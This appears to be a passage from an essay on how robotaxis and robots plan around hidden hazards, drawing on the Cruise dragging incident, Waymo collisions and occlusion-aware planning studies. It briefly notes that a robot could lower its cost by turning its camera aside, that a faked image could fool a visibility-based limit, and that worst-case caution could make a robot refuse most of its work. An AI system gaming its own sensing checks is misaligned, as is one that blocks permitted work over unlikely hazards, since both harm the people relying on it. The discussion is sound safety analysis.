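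Sources disagree about whether the taxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent calculates that it would have had to brake at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, just as she landed in its lane, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* argues that the taxi had several ways to avoid the impact, and blames software that could not recognise that a car in the next lane was about to hit a pedestrian. When the Nissan struck her, the taxi was still about 23 metres from where it would hit her, and a car travelling at 17.6 mph can stop in less than half that distance. So the taxi had room to stop, but only if its software treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake.

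### No incentive to hide, and a repair that needs no better view

The taxi's failure was a blind spot, and nothing in its software rewarded hiding the woman. The software chose its response according to the type of collision and did not search for a plan whose harm the cameras would miss. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the pull-over was meant to improve safety by moving the car to a low-risk position.

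The company's staff showed journalists a video that ended before the taxi hit her, to correct reports that blamed the taxi for the first collision. Quinn Emanuel found that the staff had not explicitly told regulators about the dragging, but that the evidence did not establish that they intended to mislead the regulators.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a defect that could make a car pull over when it should stay where it is, after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and selects the response. According to Cruise, with the update, the taxi would have stayed where it was.

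The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened its inquiry to assess whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians in general. The recall is narrower and concerns what the vehicles do after a collision.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests a more general rule that after hitting a pedestrian, the car should wait for a person to confirm remotely that it may move. The taxi's first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second, so nobody had time to check. Yet *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* reports that the remote assistance staff seemed to know of the dragging almost at once. The rule is attractive because the software doesn't need to determine what is under the car, only to treat that space as possibly occupied.

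### Driving as if somebody were there

In *occlusion-aware planning*, the planner marks every region hidden from the car's sensors and assumes that a vehicle or pedestrian may emerge from it. The strictest version accepts a plan only if the car could avoid a collision with anything that might emerge.

This implies a speed limit. Suppose the hidden region begins at a distance $d$ ahead, and something may be standing just inside it. A car at speed $v$ covers $\tau v$ during its reaction time $\tau$, and then another $v^2/2b$ while braking at a rate $b$. It can stop in time if

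$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \tau v \le d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v_{\max} = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bd}$$

With 20 m to the edge, braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.5 s, the condition becomes $v^2/12 + 0.5v = 20$. The limit is $-3 + \sqrt{249}$, or about 12.8 m/s.

| Distance to the hidden region | Highest safe speed | In km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 19.1 m/s | 69 |
| 20 m | 12.8 m/s | 46 |
| 10 m | 8.4 m/s | 30 |
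| 5 m | 5.3 m/s | 19 |
| 2 m | 2.7 m/s | 10 |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 |

If the hidden road user may be moving towards the car, the limit is lower. A cyclist approaching at 5 m/s covers $5(0.5 + v/6)$ metres before the car stops. With 20 m to the edge, this lowers the limit from 12.8 to about 8.6 m/s.

Under such a rule, if a car turns its forward sensor aside so that the hidden region begins 5 m ahead instead of 20, it must slow from 12.8 to 5.3 m/s. It then takes 19 seconds instead of 8 to travel 100 m. The robot lowered its cost by turning its camera away from the vase, but this car only loses time. The planner has to locate the hidden region but doesn't have to predict what is in it, which makes the rule vulnerable to mistakes about visibility. If a picture of an empty street covered the camera and the software marked the road as seen and clear, the speed limit would not apply.

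A planner that stores past observations can be less strict. If a region was empty a second ago and pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s, anyone in it now must be within 2 m of its edge. Leaving the region unobserved for a moment therefore restricts the car only slightly, and the restriction grows the longer the region goes unobserved.

The planner also needs to keep track of road users after they disappear from view. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) compares two driving systems in a scene where one vehicle completely hides another road user. SparseDrive, the older system, stops tracking the hidden road user and plans a route that crosses the path the road user then takes. The BeyondSight system keeps a hypothesis about where the road user is and leaves more room. The comparison illustrates the fault, but a single scene cannot show how often it occurs.

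### When caution stops the car

On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, a child could step out of any gap. If the next gap is always about 2 m ahead, the car is limited to 10 km/h for the whole street, and when a gap is right beside the bumper, the limit is zero. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, point out that a car required to be safe with certainty may be unable to move until it has complete information about the hidden area.

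The space under a parked car is an everyday example of a hidden area. In late 2025, a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away and killed a cat that had been under it for several seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). A woman was crouching beside the car to lure the cat out. A car programmed to assume an animal might be underneath whenever its sensors could not see there would never set off. It could instead be programmed to set off if its sensors had monitored all sides since the space was last known to be empty, or to wait when a person is crouching beside it.

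Engineers therefore weaken the assumption, for instance by supposing that hidden road users obey the traffic rules, but children often don't. In January 2026, a child ran out from behind a tall SUV near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo reported these speeds and also claims that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

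With the braking and reaction time used above, a car needs 8.6 m to stop from 17 mph. To allow for a child behind the SUV, the Waymo car would have had to drive slower than 17 mph whenever the edge of the hidden region was less than 8.6 m away. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* reports that regulators are asking whether 17 mph was a responsible speed there. Waymo compared its car with a human driver at the same speed, so the comparison does not show whether that speed was responsible.

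### A road over a crest

Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) show in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* that the ride depends heavily on when a planner allows for hidden traffic. Their planner builds a tree of possible speed profiles. It keeps a branch only if the car avoids the traffic it expects and can still brake from the end of the branch without hitting anything that could have come out of hiding. Among the remaining branches, the planner picks the one with the lowest cost if nothing appears, so hidden traffic limits the choice of plans without adding to their cost.

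They simulated a car approaching the crest of a hill with a target speed of 15 m/s. Near the crest, its sensor range drops from 50 m to 15 m. In one version the road beyond is clear, and in the other a stationary car is hidden there. The team compared three planners:

- A planner that ignores hidden traffic keeps close to its target speed and cannot stop in time when the stationary car comes into view.
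- The same planner with a safety filter drives normally for two seconds. Then the filter triggers emergency braking, whether or not there is a car ahead. If the road is clear, the car accelerates rapidly until the filter restricts it again.
- The new planner slows down before the crest, so the filter never has to intervene, and it can still stop for the hidden car.

With the study's maximum braking of 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 s, the formula gives a limit of about 11.3 m/s for a range of 15 m, so the car has to lose roughly a quarter of its speed. Both cautious planners avoid the collision, but only the new one accounts, during the approach, for how short the visible range will be at the crest. The same could apply to a household robot whose filter keeps interrupting a planner that does not anticipate the filter.

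The study covers only one lane and one hill, and its guarantee assumes that the car perfectly perceives everything in its line of sight. The Cruise taxi did not meet that condition, because it lost track of a woman whose legs were visible in a camera image. Nyberg and colleagues also assume limits on how fast hidden traffic moves, and their traffic rules do not describe a pedestrian thrown by another car.

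### A junction behind a parked truck

Wang and colleagues accept a small risk instead of none. In a driving simulator, they parked a truck beside a junction, and pedestrians stepped out from behind it at random times, walking at 1 m/s. For each combination of the car's position and speed, the researchers ran many simulations and recorded the share $\Psi$ without a collision in the following ten seconds. If $\Psi$ is below the target $1-\epsilon$, the controller changes speed so that

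$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -0.2\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

For example, if the target is 0.95 and $\Psi$ is 0.90, the probability of safety has to rise by at least 0.01 per second. Otherwise the car drives normally. The table gives the results of 50 runs per controller, each starting 120 m before the junction at 6 m/s.

| Controller | Runs without a collision | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a risk of 5 per cent | 98% | 23.5 s |
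| Brakes whenever there is any estimated risk | 98% | 31.4 s |
| Plans for the worst-case hidden pedestrian | 90% | 29.2 s |
| Always stops at the junction | 96% | 28.8 s |
| TransFuser, a network trained on expert driving | 70% | 19.1 s |
| Holds a set speed | 74% | 9.3 s |

Starting 180 m away at 2 m/s, the controller that brakes at any risk took 55.5 seconds, while the one with a 10 per cent risk limit took 26.9 seconds. Wang and colleagues say that the worst-case planner collided in some runs because its model of the car was inaccurate, so those collisions are weak evidence against the worst-case assumption itself.

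The safety figures are also uncertain. With 49 safe runs in 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 89 to almost 100 per cent. The pedestrians in the test appeared with the same probabilities used to calculate the risk, and nobody has such exact figures for a real street. A car that hit somebody at one junction in fifty would not be allowed on the road, so a realistic target would have to be far stricter, and I expect much of the time saved would disappear.

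### Moving to see more

A car can also change its position to get a better view. Wang and colleagues mention planners that change lanes for this purpose, but their own controller changes only the car's speed, as does the planner for the crest.

A worst-case speed limit gives a planner a reason to make such a move without any extra reward for looking. Suppose a row of parked vans puts the hidden region 5 m ahead, and moving to the outer lane takes 2 seconds but puts that region 10 m ahead. Over 100 m, staying in the lane takes 18.8 seconds, while moving out takes 14.0 seconds, including the lane change. Moving out saves time if the row is longer than about 29 m.

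But the planner has to predict how its view will change. If it calculates every future speed from the current hidden region, changing lanes will appear only to lose 2 seconds. Predicting the view is fairly easy around parked vans, because the car can work out the new lines of sight from their positions. The car must also be able to make the move safely with the view it already has, because pulling out past a van to look for oncoming traffic can itself cause a collision.

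### What carries over to a house or laboratory

Worst-case planning works for traffic because there are few kinds of hidden hazard. They are mainly vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, and each has a plausible top speed. The harm is usually a collision, and a car can respond to most surprises by braking.

A household robot can use the same method to avoid running into people and pets. At 0.5 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.2 s and braking at 1 m/s², it stops within 23 cm. If a child might run towards it from behind a door at 2 m/s, it needs only about 1.6 m of clear distance to stop before they meet. The robot would slow down at doorways and lose little time.

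The method also works for some hazards that don't move, if engineers know how fast those hazards can get worse. Suppose a hot plate heats wax by at most 2 degrees per second, and the last reliable reading was 20 degrees below the temperature limit. The robot must then lift the pan or measure again within 10 seconds of that reading. The maximum heating rate is used here in the same way as a speed limit. However, stopping isn't a safe response, because the wax will overheat if the robot freezes with the pan over the plate. Designers therefore have to find a safe fallback for each task.

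Nobody has written down such a limit for most other hazards in a home or laboratory. A cupboard may contain a stack of plates leaning against the door, and an unlabelled bottle may contain water or acid. If the robot assumes the worst about every such hazard, it will refuse most of its work, just as the colour-only filter blocked harmless pours from the opaque bottle. If it assumes the worst only about hazards on a list, it has no protection against those the list leaves out. The robot can often look first, but opening the cupboard to check may make the plates fall.

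Engineers can overlook a case even in road traffic. Cruise counted the woman's injury as the first to a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Its engineers then needed about three weeks of record searches and simulations to work out when the same fault could recur.
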